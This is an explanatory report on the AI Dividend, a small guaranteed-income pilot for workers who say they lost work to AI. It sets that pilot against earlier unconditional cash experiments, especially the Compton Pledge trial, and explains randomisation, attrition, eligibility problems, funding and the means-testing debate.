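# The AI Dividend pilot and earlier unconditional cash experiments

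## Guaranteed income, and how a pilot measures its effects

A guaranteed income is regular cash that a government or charity pays to a chosen group of people, with no rules on how they spend it and no requirement to work. Thomas Paine proposed a related idea in 1797, a lump sum for every citizen at adulthood, and in the 1960s Martin Luther King Jr. and the free-market economist Milton Friedman wanted the state to guarantee a minimum income. American interest then faded until about 2016, when it revived mainly because of fear that automation would put people out of work, according to Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income*. Since 2017 American cities and charities have tried guaranteed income in temporary programmes called pilots. One of the newest, the AI Dividend, began in March 2026 and pays up to $1,000 a month to a few dozen people who say they lost work because of AI.

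Much of the public debate is about whether recipients work less. For recipients who have already lost their jobs, the more relevant question is whether the money changes how soon they return to work and what sort of job they get.

### Kinds of cash programme

Programmes called "basic income" differ in who gets the money, whether it goes to a person or a household, whether it comes with conditions and whether it replaces other benefits (IMF, 2018). A result from one kind of programme may therefore not carry over to another.

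Universal basic income (UBI) is the strictest version of guaranteed income. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity, defines it in *About basic income* as a periodic cash payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. Alaska's Permanent Fund comes close, paying every resident once a year in an amount that varies with the state's oil revenue. In 2019 each resident received $1,606, far too little to live on.

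A guaranteed income, unlike a basic income, need not go to everyone. Baby's First Years, for example, paid $333 a month to low-income new mothers in four American cities. The AI Dividend is also a guaranteed income, although news stories have called it a basic income. When BIEN reposted one of those stories, it added a note that this use of the term did not meet its definition.

Under a negative income tax, the version Friedman favoured, the payment shrinks as earnings rise. Ontario's pilot worked this way. According to the LSE account, a single person could get up to $16,989 a year, less 50% of anything they earned. Someone who earned $10,000 got $11,989, and the payment ran out at about $34,000. The large American income experiments of the 1970s also tested negative income taxes, which is why Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute excluded them from the count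 of recent pilots in their 2026 review, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*.

Roelen, Palermo and Prencipe (2018), in *'Cash Plus'*, described cash-plus programmes as regular cash payments with extra components or links to existing services, meant to achieve goals that cash alone tends to miss. Ujana Salama, a Tanzanian programme for young people, is one example. For displaced workers, the "plus" would usually be retraining.

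### Why cash could change how much people work

Suppose someone earns $20 an hour and is deciding whether to work 80 hours this month or 81. Leaving out tax and other benefits, their total income looks like this:

| | 80 hours | 81 hours | Gain from the extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | $1,600 | $1,620 | $20 |
| Guaranteed income of $1,000 a month | $2,600 | $2,620 | $20 |
| Negative income tax of $1,400 a month, less half of earnings | $2,200 | $2,210 | $10 |

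The guaranteed income makes this person $1,000 richer without changing the reward for the extra hour of work, whereas the negative income tax halves that reward. Economists call the response to a changed reward the substitution effect. A payment that does not depend on earnings does not produce this effect, and it does not stop when the person starts a new job.

People may still work less, because they need the money less. If the worker in the table has $2,600 of monthly bills, they must work 130 hours to cover them without the payment and 80 hours with it. Some people will take part of that difference as free time. The income effect is the change in how much people work because they have more money, when the reward for an extra hour stays the same.

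The estimates that Corinth and Mayhew collected of how much unearned income reduces work vary widely. A review for the Congressional Budget Office implies that a 10% rise in income lowers employment by between 0% and 1%. One study of Alaska's payments found no effect on work, while American lottery winners cut their earnings by 52 cents for every extra dollar of unearned income. It is hard to generalise from lottery players, though, because they may be richer and fonder of risk than the people a guaranteed income would go to, as Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), who ran one of the largest recent American trials, noted in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*.

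Guaranteed income may also lead people to work more. The advocacy group Mayors for a Guaranteed Income argues that cash can pay for the childcare or car repair someone needs to take a job. Vivalt and colleagues write that savings can also let people wait for a job that suits them, start a business or train for something new.

For someone who has just lost a job, several of these benefits look like harm at first. If a laid-off translator spends six months on a nursing course, a survey in month five will count them as out of work, and the cash will appear to have reduced employment. Two years later, the translator might be working as a nurse or still looking for a job. Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger, so researchers have to measure it and choose carefully when to do so.

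### The trouble with before and after

In a hypothetical pilot, a charity pays $1,000 a month to each of 100 people who have just lost their jobs. A year later, 62 of them are working. Since none were working at the start, the charity could truthfully announce that employment among its recipients had risen from zero to 62%.

Most of those 62 people would probably have found work anyway, because people who join a programme at their lowest point nearly always improve afterwards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) covers 3.3 million Americans who had held a job for at least three years and lost it between 2023 and 2025 because the employer closed or moved, had too little work for them or abolished the position. By January 2026, 66.1% had jobs again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% were outside the labour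 force. This gives an idea of how many people recover without a pilot. The rate may not hold for people displaced by AI, whose old occupations may be shrinking, and some of those counted had had up to three years to look for work.

Employment and income also rose among recipients in the trial that Vivalt and colleagues ran, but they rose more among people who did not get the $1,000 a month. The trial enrolled people during the pandemic, when unemployment was high. According to *Key Findings* by OpenResearch, the nonprofit behind the trial, the share of recipients with a job rose from 58% at enrolment to 72% at the end, while the comparison group's share rose from 59% to 74%. Recipients' household income, excluding the payments, rose from about $30,000 a year to $45,700 by the third year. Comparison households started at the same level and reached $51,000.

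*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, which funds and promotes guaranteed income, reports as its first finding that full-time work rose substantially among participants in nearly 60% of programmes. Its evidence includes randomised trials, weaker study designs and participants' own reports. A rise among participants tells us little about the effect of the cash unless we know how full-time work changed among similar people who did not receive it.

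The error can also run the other way. If AI keeps taking work from an occupation, recipients' pay may fall all year even if the cash helped by keeping it from falling further.

### The control group

Ideally, the charity would compare how the 100 people it paid fare with how the same people would have fared without the money. It can't observe that, but it can approximate it with a randomised controlled trial. If 200 people apply, a computer randomly picks 100 to get the money, and the other 100, who don't get it, are the control group.

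The lottery matters more than the mere existence of a second group. If staff picked the recipients, they might choose the most desperate, or the most organised, and those people would have fared differently with or without cash. When chance decides, the groups are alike on average in age, savings, skill and luck, including in ways that nobody thought to measure. Some accidental differences remain, and they tend to shrink as the groups grow, as J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* explains. (J-PAL is a research network whose members have run more than 1,100 such trials.)

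After a year, 62 of the 100 recipients are working, compared with 66 of the 100 controls. The treatment effect is the difference between 62% and 66%, a fall of four percentage points. This is also a fall of about 6%, since four is about 6% of 66, and press reports often confuse the two figures.

Four points is a net figure, and very different effects could produce the same average. Of every hundred people, the cash might have kept four out of work and made no difference to the rest. Or it might have helped six into jobs and let ten others stay out longer.

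The cash might also have had no effect. The lottery may by chance have put fewer of the people who were going to find work anyway among the recipients. A test of statistical significance estimates how often the lottery alone would produce a gap at least this big if the cash had no effect. Here, it would do so more than half the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when that figure is below 5%, which would require a gap of about 14 points with 100 people in each group. The invented results are reasonably consistent with anything from a 17-point fall in employment to a 9-point rise.

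So the charity can't conclude either that its cash reduced work or that it had no effect on work. People make the second mistake more often, but a finding of "no significant effect" in a small trial mostly reflects the trial's size.

### People who decline, and people who disappear

Suppose ten of the 100 people who won the lottery never take the money, perhaps because they had already found jobs and felt awkward about accepting it. Nine of the ten are working at the end of the year. Dropping them from the analysis because they got no cash would exaggerate the effect. It would leave 53 workers among 90 recipients, or 59%, and change the estimate from minus four percentage points to minus seven.

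The cash is the same, but the analyst has removed ten unusually employable people from only the group offered the money. The control group also contains people who would have turned it down, but they can't be identified. So researchers compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, which they call an intention-to-treat analysis. This gives the effect of offering the programme, which is often what a government wants to know, because some people would decline the real programme too. J-PAL's *Data analysis* gives a valid way to calculate the effect on those who took the money. If nobody in the control group got the cash, and the offer made no difference to those who declined it, that effect is the effect of the offer divided by the share who accepted. Here that is minus four divided by 0.9, or about minus 4.4 points.

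Attrition, the share of participants whose later outcomes are missing, does more damage. Recipients have a reason to stay in touch with the people who pay them. Controls have much less reason to, and those with new jobs are busy. Suppose ten recipients don't answer the final survey, six of whom are working, and 30 controls don't answer, 25 of whom are working. The charity sees 56 workers among 90 recipients, or 62%, and 41 among 70 controls, or 59%. The true four-point fall looks like a rise of nearly four points, even though the trial was properly randomised and nobody was dishonest.

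Overall attrition in that example is 20%. Attrition averaged 37% across the randomised American pilots for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate a rate.

Losing people does less harm when the losses are unrelated to the payment or to work, because the trial then only gets smaller. Researchers can check whether the two groups lost people at different rates and whether those who were lost looked different at the start, but they can't see the missing outcomes. They can still calculate the extremes. If every missing recipient had a job and no missing control did, the effect in the example would be plus 25 points. With the reverse assumption, it would be minus 15. J-PAL notes that ranges like this can be too wide to be useful, and this one is.

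It is better to keep participants in a study than to correct for their absence later. In the trial that Vivalt and colleagues ran, the controls got $50 a month, and 96% of participants answered the final survey. The researchers also used state unemployment-insurance records, which include the earnings employers report even for workers who don't answer surveys. But freelancers, such as illustrators and copywriters whose work AI may displace, have no employer to report their earnings, so a pilot that enrols many of them still depends on surveys.

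## The AI Dividend: who is paid, how much and on what terms

Two American nonprofits run the AI Dividend. The Fund for Guaranteed Income (F4GI), a public charity, is the one with experience of paying people. It started in August 2020, according to its profile on the donation site Propeller, and helped to run cash pilots in Compton and Long Beach, California. It had paid out more than $25 million before the AI Dividend began, according to AICV's *First AI-Specific Cash Assistance Program Launches as UBI Debate Accelerates* (2026), a brief written for California's Coachella Valley. Some reports name the AI Commons Project as the operator, but Gizmodo explains that it is a subsidiary of F4GI.

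The other partner, What We Will, is much newer. It began as part of the Tech Workers Coalition, a grassroots labour organisation, in response to the mass layoffs of 2025 and 2026. Its founder, Kaitlin Cort, is a software engineer who has spent years teaching and mentoring people trying to enter the industry. On its website, What We Will calls itself a worker centre and campaigns for longer notice of layoffs, a 32-hour week, and either expanded unemployment insurance or basic income pilots. In March 2026 it said there that its programmes were still in development and appealed for funding and volunteers.

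The organisers are both helping people in trouble and making a case for a policy. Cort and F4GI's executive director, Nicholas Salazar, said they wanted to test what a safety net for widespread AI disruption could look like, according to Business Insider's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* (2026). Their pilot is separate from the legislative plan of the same name that Alex Bores, then a candidate for federal office, proposed in April. His plan would pay Americans directly only if AI displaced workers on a meaningful scale, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026).

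### Who gets in

According to Gadget Review's *Laid Off by AI?*, applicants fill in a survey on the AI Commons Project's website about how AI has disrupted their work. Staff then decide who is eligible and choose recipients on a rolling basis rather than by lottery after a deadline.

The programme is for people who have lost "pay, jobs, or opportunities" to AI, according to the March article that BIEN reposted. This includes people who haven't been laid off, such as an illustrator whose clients now pay half as much to have AI images touched up, or a graduate who can't find a first job because companies have stopped hiring juniors. The organisers do not appear to have published a rule on what evidence an applicant needs or how much of the loss AI has to account for, so in practice applicants qualify if they say they lost work to AI and the staff believe them.

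Cort has said that the programme is for workers outside tech too, and the organisers want to include call centre staff, copywriters, journalists, creative workers and data annotators, who label the examples from which AI systems learn. Even so, many of the first recipients came from tech. Cort told the journalist Brian Merchant in March that they included low-income tech workers, aspiring software engineers who had never found a job in the field, and people who had been looking for work for more than a year after being laid off. She said that AI had hit software engineering especially hard and that many of her students were struggling. The early group may therefore reflect the organisers' existing contacts as well as which workers AI has hurt most.

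Salazar told Business Insider that some participants face homelessness. Dean Grey, the one recipient the publication interviewed at length, used to drive trucks. He retrained through several coding bootcamps and got a short-term contract, but when that ended he sent out hundreds of applications without finding another job.

By May there were nearly 50 participants. Business Insider also reported that the AI Dividend was working with hundreds of laid-off workers, about 270 of them from the software company Oracle. Most of these people can't have been receiving the stipend, since they outnumbered the participants several times over. Their contact with the organisers seems to have begun with a labour dispute. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) recounts that laid-off Oracle workers in several countries met through Cort in April and set up a Slack messaging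 channel that grew to hundreds of members. More than 600 signed a letter asking for higher severance pay and longer health cover. Oracle answered that it would accept only individual letters, so they sent those too but got nothing.

Cort told Business Insider that many of these workers had spent years on one part of an old code base, often in Java, and had not kept up with newer tools. An experienced engineer with savings and severance pay may mostly need new skills, while a graduate who has never had a job needs rent money and a first employer.

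### What recipients get

In March, the pilot offered 25 to 50 people $1,000 a month for a year with no conditions, according to both the article that BIEN reposted and the AICV brief. The first payments went out late that month. But by May, Business Insider was reporting a stipend of "up to" $1,000, and Salazar said that support would last between six and 12 months.

Salazar also called the programme conditional, which seems to contradict "no strings". He was explaining that it is not a UBI because only AI-displaced workers can get it. Every guaranteed income for a chosen group is conditional in that sense, even if the money comes without strings. His remark does not show that the organisers added new duties between March and May.

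The meaning of "up to" is less clear. The organisers may pay some people less so that the money reaches more of them, or they may reduce the payment when a recipient starts earning, which would weaken the incentive to work. A recipient who took a part-time job at $1,200 a month would be $1,200 a month better off if the $1,000 continued, but only $200 better off if it stopped, and some people would then reasonably turn the job down. The length of support is similarly unclear, since "six to 12 months" could mean a fixed term that differs between people or a payment that ends when someone finds work. None of the reports mentions a rule that cuts or ends payments when a recipient starts earning, and the promise made in March suggests that there isn't one.

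The AI Dividend is a cash-plus programme, offering mentoring, training and group projects along with the cash. Moneywise reports Salazar as saying that the programme "combines cash with reskilling" because learning to work with AI takes time, money and connections. Cort told Business Insider that video courses are not enough and that people need in-person mentoring and a project to put on their résumé, ideally one with real users. On its website, What We Will describes a plan to match tech workers with neighbourhood businesses and local government offices, for which they would build software under supervision.

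Grey's project is a chatbot that answers newly unemployed people's questions about health care, unemployment benefits and networking. He has described a routine much like a software job, with a short team meeting every morning, a weekly session with mentors, and programming in pairs with more experienced engineers. He had fallen behind on all his bills, and he said the stipend let him concentrate on this work. He also said in May that the curriculum was still developing, so people who joined in March may have had quite different training from those who joined in the summer.

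Recipients do not have to take part in the mentoring or projects, as far as the published accounts show. Business Insider describes these as offered alongside the stipend, and neither it nor the March reports mention a duty to attend, look for work or account for spending. The organisers plan to collect data on how the money helps, according to Moneywise, presumably through surveys or interviews. It is unclear whether a recipient could refuse to answer and still be paid. Even without a formal rule, someone who relies on the stipend for rent may not feel free to skip a meeting with the organisers.

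### What the money can pay for

The AI Dividend started with $300,000. The table shows what different versions of the programme would cost in payments alone, excluding staff, mentors and software.

| Monthly payment | People | Months | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25 | 12 | $300,000 |
| $1,000 | 50 | 6 | $300,000 |
| $500 | 50 | 12 | $300,000 |
| $1,000 | 50 | 12 | $600,000 |
| $1,000 | 250 | 12 | $3,000,000 |

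The initial money could therefore cover the March offer for 25 people but not for 50. With nearly 50 people enrolled, the organisers had to raise more, pay less or stop sooner. The phrases "up to $1,000" and "six to 12 months" would fit a budget too small to pay everyone in full for a year, though the organisers have not given that as the reason. If 48 people had all started on the full amount in late March, the sixth payment in late August would have left $12,000, a quarter of what was needed for September. Rolling admission would have made the money last somewhat longer.

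The organisers planned to distribute much more, $3 million in 2026, and meant to raise it by pushing the big AI companies to contribute, according to the article that BIEN reposted. This would have been hard even with willing donors. Someone who joined in March could receive at most ten monthly payments that year, so distributing $3 million would have required 300 people on the full stipend from March. Business Insider wrote in May that the programme "will distribute" $3 million over one year, which makes the plan sound more certain than it was.

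F4GI was asking AI companies, including Anthropic, for contributions, but none of the major ones had publicly committed money when the programme launched, according to AICV. As of December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have named any donors, announced that they have raised more than the first $300,000, or published any results. Most of the public information about the programme's effects comes from Grey, who called the monthly payments "amazing" and said that the structure and company had given him the confidence to move forward. His account is good evidence that the money mattered to him, but it doesn't show whether he will find a job sooner because of it.

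AI companies have backed a different approach. In June, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and the former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, launched a nonprofit called RAISE US with more than $500 million, over 1,600 times what the AI Dividend started with (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Its partners include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Amazon and Microsoft. RAISE US will spend its money on new forms of education and training, beginning in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and is looking at tax changes and other incentives to keep people in work. Boak mentions no cash payments to workers. The companies may prefer training because they think it works better, or because it is easier to defend politically than a monthly cheque. Either way, the AI Dividend's organisers were trying to raise money for cash payments from an industry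 whose largest public commitment of the year in this area went to training.

### Did AI take the job?

The staff who read the applications have to judge whether AI caused a job loss, which economists struggle to do even with data on millions of workers. An applicant knows that they lost a job, and perhaps what their manager said about it, but usually not what the company would have done without AI.

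The most obvious evidence that AI caused a layoff is the employer's stated reason. AI featured in 59% of the reasons given for tech layoffs in 2025, according to Union of the Future Unemployed, an organising plan from early 2026 on the same web account as What We Will's site. But a company that hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, which critics call "AI washing". Companies may also keep quiet about AI when it was the cause, because replacing people with software angers the remaining staff and attracts bad press.

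Bansal writes that close to 400,000 tech workers lost their jobs between the start of 2025 and June 2026, several of them explicitly because of their company's increased focus on AI. Even if that explanation is honest, it can be ambiguous. The company might have software that now does the dismissed worker's tasks. Or it might have cut a profitable but unfashionable product to pay for data centres, in which case neither people nor software do the old work any more. The Oracle workers make a third kind of claim, that the company used them to train AI systems and then fired them. Oracle did not respond to Bansal's request for comment.

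Industry-wide statistics have a similar problem. Union of the Future Unemployed notes that software job postings on the recruitment site Indeed have fallen 71% since February 2022 and are now 33% below their pre-pandemic level. These figures imply that postings in February 2022 were about 2.3 times the pre-pandemic level, so about 80% of the fall since then only reversed the pandemic hiring boom. February 2022 was also nine months before the release of ChatGPT. AI might still explain why postings fell so far below the pre-pandemic level, or why they have not recovered, but the 71% figure is little help in estimating how many programmers AI displaced. The plan itself lists pandemic over-hiring, economic uncertainty and managers' wish to reassert control as other causes of the layoffs.

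A better method is to compare workers whose jobs AI could affect a lot with those whose jobs it could affect less. This removes the effect of anything that hits both groups, such as a general slowdown. Moneywise cites Stanford research of this kind, which found a 13% fall in employment among early-career workers in exposed occupations. This is stronger evidence than a count of press releases, and it fits what Cort says she has seen among her students. The method also picks up people whom layoff counts miss, such as graduates who can't find a job because companies leave junior posts empty after someone resigns.

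The comparison can still mislead if something other than AI hit the exposed group harder. Software development is among the occupations most exposed to AI, and it also had one of the largest pandemic booms. Companies that stop expanding tend to cut junior hiring first. Researchers can try to adjust for this, for example by comparing younger and older workers in the same company, but that does not fully solve the problem if the company would have stopped hiring juniors even without AI.

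Even if the 13% fall is exactly right and entirely due to AI, the AI Dividend's staff couldn't use it to decide whom to admit. If 90 of 100 young programmers would have had jobs without AI, a 13% fall removes about 12 of those jobs. That leaves 22 people out of work, 12 because of AI and ten for other reasons. All 22 could sincerely fill in the survey, because they have sent hundreds of applications and read that AI is doing junior programmers' work. Neither they nor the staff can tell which 12 would otherwise have been hired. In Grey's case, AI may have ended demand for people with his skills, or he may have left a bootcamp just as employers could choose from experienced engineers whom the big companies had let go.

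Requiring proof of displacement by AI would not help much. It would favour people whose employers had blamed AI in writing, and a strict test would exclude graduates and freelancers who have no employer to provide such a statement. A loose test admits some people whom AI did not displace. This hardly matters if the aim is relief, because they need the money too. It matters more if the organisers want to draw conclusions about AI-displaced workers, since an unknown share of the participants would be unemployed for other reasons.

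Union of the Future Unemployed concedes that the full picture "will take years to emerge" but argues that waiting for proof would leave workers without support when they most need it. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, similarly calls the pace and size of AI job losses uncertain and says that this is no excuse for not helping workers now. This is a reasonable argument for doing something, but a weaker one for a programme that admits people according to why they lost their jobs, because nobody can yet measure that well.

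### Luck's case for means-tested aid

Philip Luck directs the economics programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He told Business Insider that governments already struggle to balance their budgets, and that he could not see any of them making monthly payments to a large part of the population. He also doubts the premise behind such payments, since he finds it hard to imagine an economy that doesn't need most people's labour. He would rather expand unemployment insurance and anti-poverty programmes, which he thinks make sense for people who need to learn new skills or are close to retirement. Because money is limited, he says, governments should use well-designed means tests to direct it to those who need it most.

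Salazar replies that the AI Dividend is not a UBI because it goes to a particular group for a limited time and comes with training. This is a good answer on cost. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult, roughly 270 million people, would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million long-tenured workers who lost their jobs over three years, or about 1.1 million a year. Paying each of them $1,000 a month for 12 months would cost around $13 billion a year, less than 0.5% as much. The actual cost would be higher because that count excludes people who had held their jobs for less than three years and graduates who never got one, but it would still be far below that of a universal payment.

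Salazar's answer does not address the other half of Luck's argument, that aid should be based on need. A cashier whose shop closed may have the same rent and savings as a copywriter whose clients switched to a chatbot, but the AI Dividend would consider only the copywriter. In practice the organisers also seem to weigh need, since many of the first recipients had low incomes, but they do not appear to have published an income limit.

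Unemployment insurance covers people who lose a job through no fault of their own, whether or not AI was responsible. It can also pay more than the AI Dividend, whose $1,000 a month comes to about $231 a week. The maximum weekly benefit is $235 in Mississippi and $1,104 in Massachusetts, according to Union of the Future Unemployed. In the plan's example, someone receives $400 a week for 26 weeks. That comes to $10,400 in half a year, nearly as much as the $12,000 the AI Dividend promised for a full year.

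Many of the people the AI Dividend was set up for can't get unemployment benefits. A graduate who has never had a job has no earnings record on which to base a claim. Freelancers usually don't qualify either, and in most states benefits run out after about six months, so recipients who had been looking for work for more than a year would have long since exhausted them. Union of the Future Unemployed cites federal figures showing that only 61% of eligible unemployed workers claim benefits, and that red tape deters about a third of the rest. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) said the system was not ready for widespread, long-term unemployment and called for wholesale reform, including simpler applications and wider eligibility for people with little work history. He added that a benefit period long enough to find a similar job in normal times may be too short to retrain for a different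 occupation.

Luck would presumably welcome those reforms, since he wants to scale the system up. What We Will's own demands include expanded unemployment insurance, so the two sides are closer than they sound in a debate about UBI. They still differ on means testing. A means test saves money, but it can weaken the incentive to work, as a negative income tax does. Unemployment insurance can do the same, since it normally stops when a full-time job starts. A fixed payment avoids this but gives money to some people who no longer need it.

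Which approach is better also depends on how AI affects the job market. *Resilient by Design*, by the economist Ioana Marinescu, argues that if AI causes only short spells of unemployment, governments should insure workers against lost income and help them move to other sectors. If it causes lasting mass unemployment, an income guarantee makes more sense, and there is less point in pushing people towards jobs that don't exist. Since nobody knows which will happen, Marinescu proposes setting up both kinds of support. The first would extend unemployment benefits for workers displaced by AI and add retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. The second would give everyone a small cash payment, funded by a tax on the digital sector, and governments could increase the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy.

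The AI Dividend has more in common with the first part, despite the "basic income" label. It offers temporary support on the assumption that participants can find other work, and Salazar says the goal is to help them "transition and find another job". If that assumption is wrong, six to 12 months of cash will only postpone their money troubles.

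## The Compton Pledge, 2021–2023

F4GI's first programme was much larger than the AI Dividend. The Compton Pledge paid about 800 low-income families in Compton, a city in Los Angeles County, for two years. F4GI launched it with Aja Brown, then the mayor, in December 2020, when no American programme of its kind was larger. The charity hoped to reach people the welfare state had left out, such as undocumented immigrants and former prisoners, according to its *The People's Pledge*.

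The program chose recipients by lottery from the eligible families. Eighteen months later, recipients were less afraid of eviction than the control group, but their income from other sources had grown more slowly. They also reported spending less, and nobody has fully explained why.

### How the trial worked

Economists and other social scientists from several universities and the Jain Family Institute led the evaluation. The institute is a research organisation that supports guaranteed income and helped to run the pilot. The researchers recruited people from voter lists, the public housing list, community organisations and random phone numbers (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *The Design and Impact of Cash Transfers*). They invited people to join a study of well-being and did not mention cash, so that people wouldn't sign up just for the money.

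Households qualified if they lived in Compton, had a member aged 23 to 57 and had an income below 220% of the federal poverty line. The organisers excluded anyone on either of two federal benefits, mainly for disabled people, that the cash might have reduced. Of the 2,097 households in the study, 695 were chosen by lottery to be offered payments and the other 1,402 formed the control group. More than half of the chosen households were below the poverty line.

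A household with no children got $300 a month, one with a single child $450, and one with two or more $600. A second lottery put 345 of the households on twice-monthly payments and 350 on quarterly lump sums that came to the same total. Another new charity, the Compton Community Development Corporation, held the money, and F4GI sent it out by debit card, bank transfer or payment app. F4GI completed 99.9% of the payments, and state and local agencies agreed not to count the cash against most recipients' other benefits. The organisers had set aside $500,000 to compensate anyone who lost benefits anyway, and had not needed it by the time the paper came out.

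Seventy of the 695 households never received the money, mostly because the organisers couldn't reach them. The researchers kept these households in the comparison, so the results measure the effect of offering the cash, whether or not a household received it. Among the households that answered the main survey, the average payment was $450 a month, counting those that got nothing.

That survey ran from May to September 2022, when recipients still had about six months of payments to come. Only 51% of households completed it, 54% of those offered the cash and 50% of the controls. The two rates are reassuringly close, and the people who answered looked similar in both groups. But half the outcomes are missing, and under the most extreme assumptions about them, the effect on employment could be anything from a rise of almost 50 percentage points to a fall of about the same size. Both extremes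 are very unlikely, but the researchers couldn't check their survey against official earnings records because too few participants gave permission.

### Incomes rose in both groups

The best-known result is that recipients' household income, excluding the payments, was $333 a month lower than the control group's. Compton's businesses were reopening, and both groups were better off in 2022 than in January 2021, just before the payments began, so the difference does not mean that recipients' income fell.

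| | January 2021 | Mid-2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients with paid work | 61% | 67% | +6 points |
| Controls with paid work | 58% | 73% | +15 points |
| Recipients' monthly household income | $2,390 | $2,848 | +$458 |
| Controls' monthly household income | $2,566 | $3,341 | +$775 |

Recipients' income rose by $317 less than the controls' did. After adjusting for differences between the groups, such as the recipients' slightly lower income at the start, Balakrishnan and colleagues put the gap at $333. Their other main estimates are below. The last column, calculated from their standard errors, shows the range of true effects reasonably consistent with each result.

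| Outcome after 18 months | Control group average | Effect of the offer | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In paid work | 73% | −5 points | −11 to +1 |
| In paid work, among those who worked 20 or more hours a week at the start | 90% | −2 points | −8 to +4 |
| In paid work, among those who worked less than 20 hours at the start | 54% | −13 points | −25 to −1 |
| Hours worked per week | 26.4 | 0.0 | −2.9 to +2.9 |
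| Monthly household income without the payment | $3,341 | −$333 | −$574 to −$92 |
| Monthly household income with the payment | $3,341 | +$92 | −$155 to +$339 |
| Monthly spending | $2,945 | −$302 | −$484 to −$120 |
| Debt, excluding housing | $19,142 | −$2,190 | −$5,316 to +$936 |
| Housing security | – | +0.29 SD | +0.15 to +0.43 |
| Psychological well-being | – | +0.05 SD | −0.09 to +0.19 |
| Financial security | – | +0.03 SD | −0.11 to +0.17 |

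The last three rows are indexes built from several survey questions and measured in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.29 SD would move someone from the middle of the control group to a little above the 60th percentile. Nearly all of the gain in housing security came from one question about how likely people thought they were to be evicted. *Guaranteed Income In The Wild* (Landry, 2024), a Jain Family Institute review of the large American pilots, reports that recipients also slept about 25 minutes longer a night than controls, who got only five and a half hours.

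The income result implies that households lost about 74 cents of other income for each dollar of cash. That is more than the 52 cents for American lottery winners, but the estimate ranges from 20 cents to $1.28. The upper end is hard to believe because it would mean that the cash lowered families' total income.

About half of the $333 came from recipients' own earnings, which were $162 lower than the controls'. Most of the rest came from other people in the household. Because they found no change in average hours, Balakrishnan and colleagues infer that some recipients moved into lower-paid jobs. That may be right, but a fall in hours too small for the trial to detect reliably could also explain the difference. Controls earned around $17 an hour, so working just over two hours less a week would account for the whole $162.

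### Who worked less?

People who worked at least 20 hours a week when the programme began mostly kept working. The researchers found no significant change in employment among this group, which they call full-time, and their estimate rules out a fall of more than about eight percentage points.

The "part-time" label is misleading because it covers everyone outside the full-time group. Of the 1,074 people surveyed, 625 had reported some paid work in January 2021, and 576 were in the full-time group. That leaves only about 50 part-time workers among the 498 people in the "part-time" group. The other nine in ten had no paid work.

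So the 13-point fall mainly reflects people without jobs. Eighteen months later, 54% of the controls in this group were working, compared with 42% of the recipients. This worrying difference is probably the trial's most relevant result for a programme like the AI Dividend.

This result is also one of the less certain ones. The researchers had planned four subgroup comparisons in advance, by sex, income, race and receipt of a federal child benefit, but not this one. The true effect could plausibly be as small as one point. The estimates for the two groups differ by 11 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so the cash may have affected both groups equally.

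Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that recipients may have stayed at home to look after relatives or to avoid Covid. Recipients spent less on transport and on care for children and elderly relatives, which fits that explanation. But Landry notes that they did not report more time on unpaid care. They may have felt less pressure to take the first job available. The survey can't distinguish parents who wanted a few more months with a baby from workers who were holding out for better shifts.

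### Did families pay off their debts?

Recipients had slightly more money than controls when the payments are included, but they reported spending $302 a month less. The difference was spread across rent, utilities, phone bills, transport and other categories. The researchers think families used the cash to pay off debt, build savings or buy large items such as cars, which the spending figure leaves out.

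They check this with arithmetic. Recipient households had $92 a month more coming in and $302 less going out, which implies savings of $394 a month, or $7,092 over 18 months. The survey found that recipients had $2,190 less debt and $308 more in assets than controls, so their net worth was $2,498 higher. The implied savings are more than enough to cover this difference.

They are nearly three times as much as needed, and about $4,600 is unaccounted for. Since these estimates are imprecise, this may not be a real contradiction. The effects on debt and net worth are also not statistically significant, so the survey doesn't establish that families reduced their debts at all. Landry calls the fall in spending puzzling and the debt result "not close to statistically significant", though he adds that the study can't rule out a reduction as large as $5,000.

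The same calculation gives very different results for the two payment schedules. Households paid twice a month should have saved about $5,400, and their net worth was $5,079 higher than the control group's. Households paid quarterly should have saved $9,000, but their net worth was $337 lower than the control group's. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the quarterly group's spending remains a puzzle.

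Another possibility is that recipients already spent less than controls before the programme started. The researchers did not ask about spending at the outset, so they can't check. At the end, home ownership was six percentage points lower among recipients than among controls. Hardly anyone had moved, so the researchers suspect that this gap was there from the beginning. If the recipients who answered the survey were a little worse off to start with, that might also explain part of the difference in spending. After seeing their first results, the researchers ran a shorter survey in summer 2023 that asked about spending since the payments began. They found no effect on most of the outcomes that might have explained the original finding.

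Even so, repaying debt is a sensible use for a temporary payment. Someone who owes $1,000 less on a credit card charging 20% interest saves about $200 a year, even after the cash payments stop. Measuring only what people bought would miss this benefit, which is why Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that consumption is too narrow a measure of whether cash helped.

### Twice a month or once a quarter

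A small, regular payment resembles a wage, so the researchers expected it to help with weekly bills but also to replace work more readily than a lump sum would. They expected a lump sum to be better for large purchases. In Kenya, where many families can't easily borrow, larger and less frequent payments had helped people buy durable goods.

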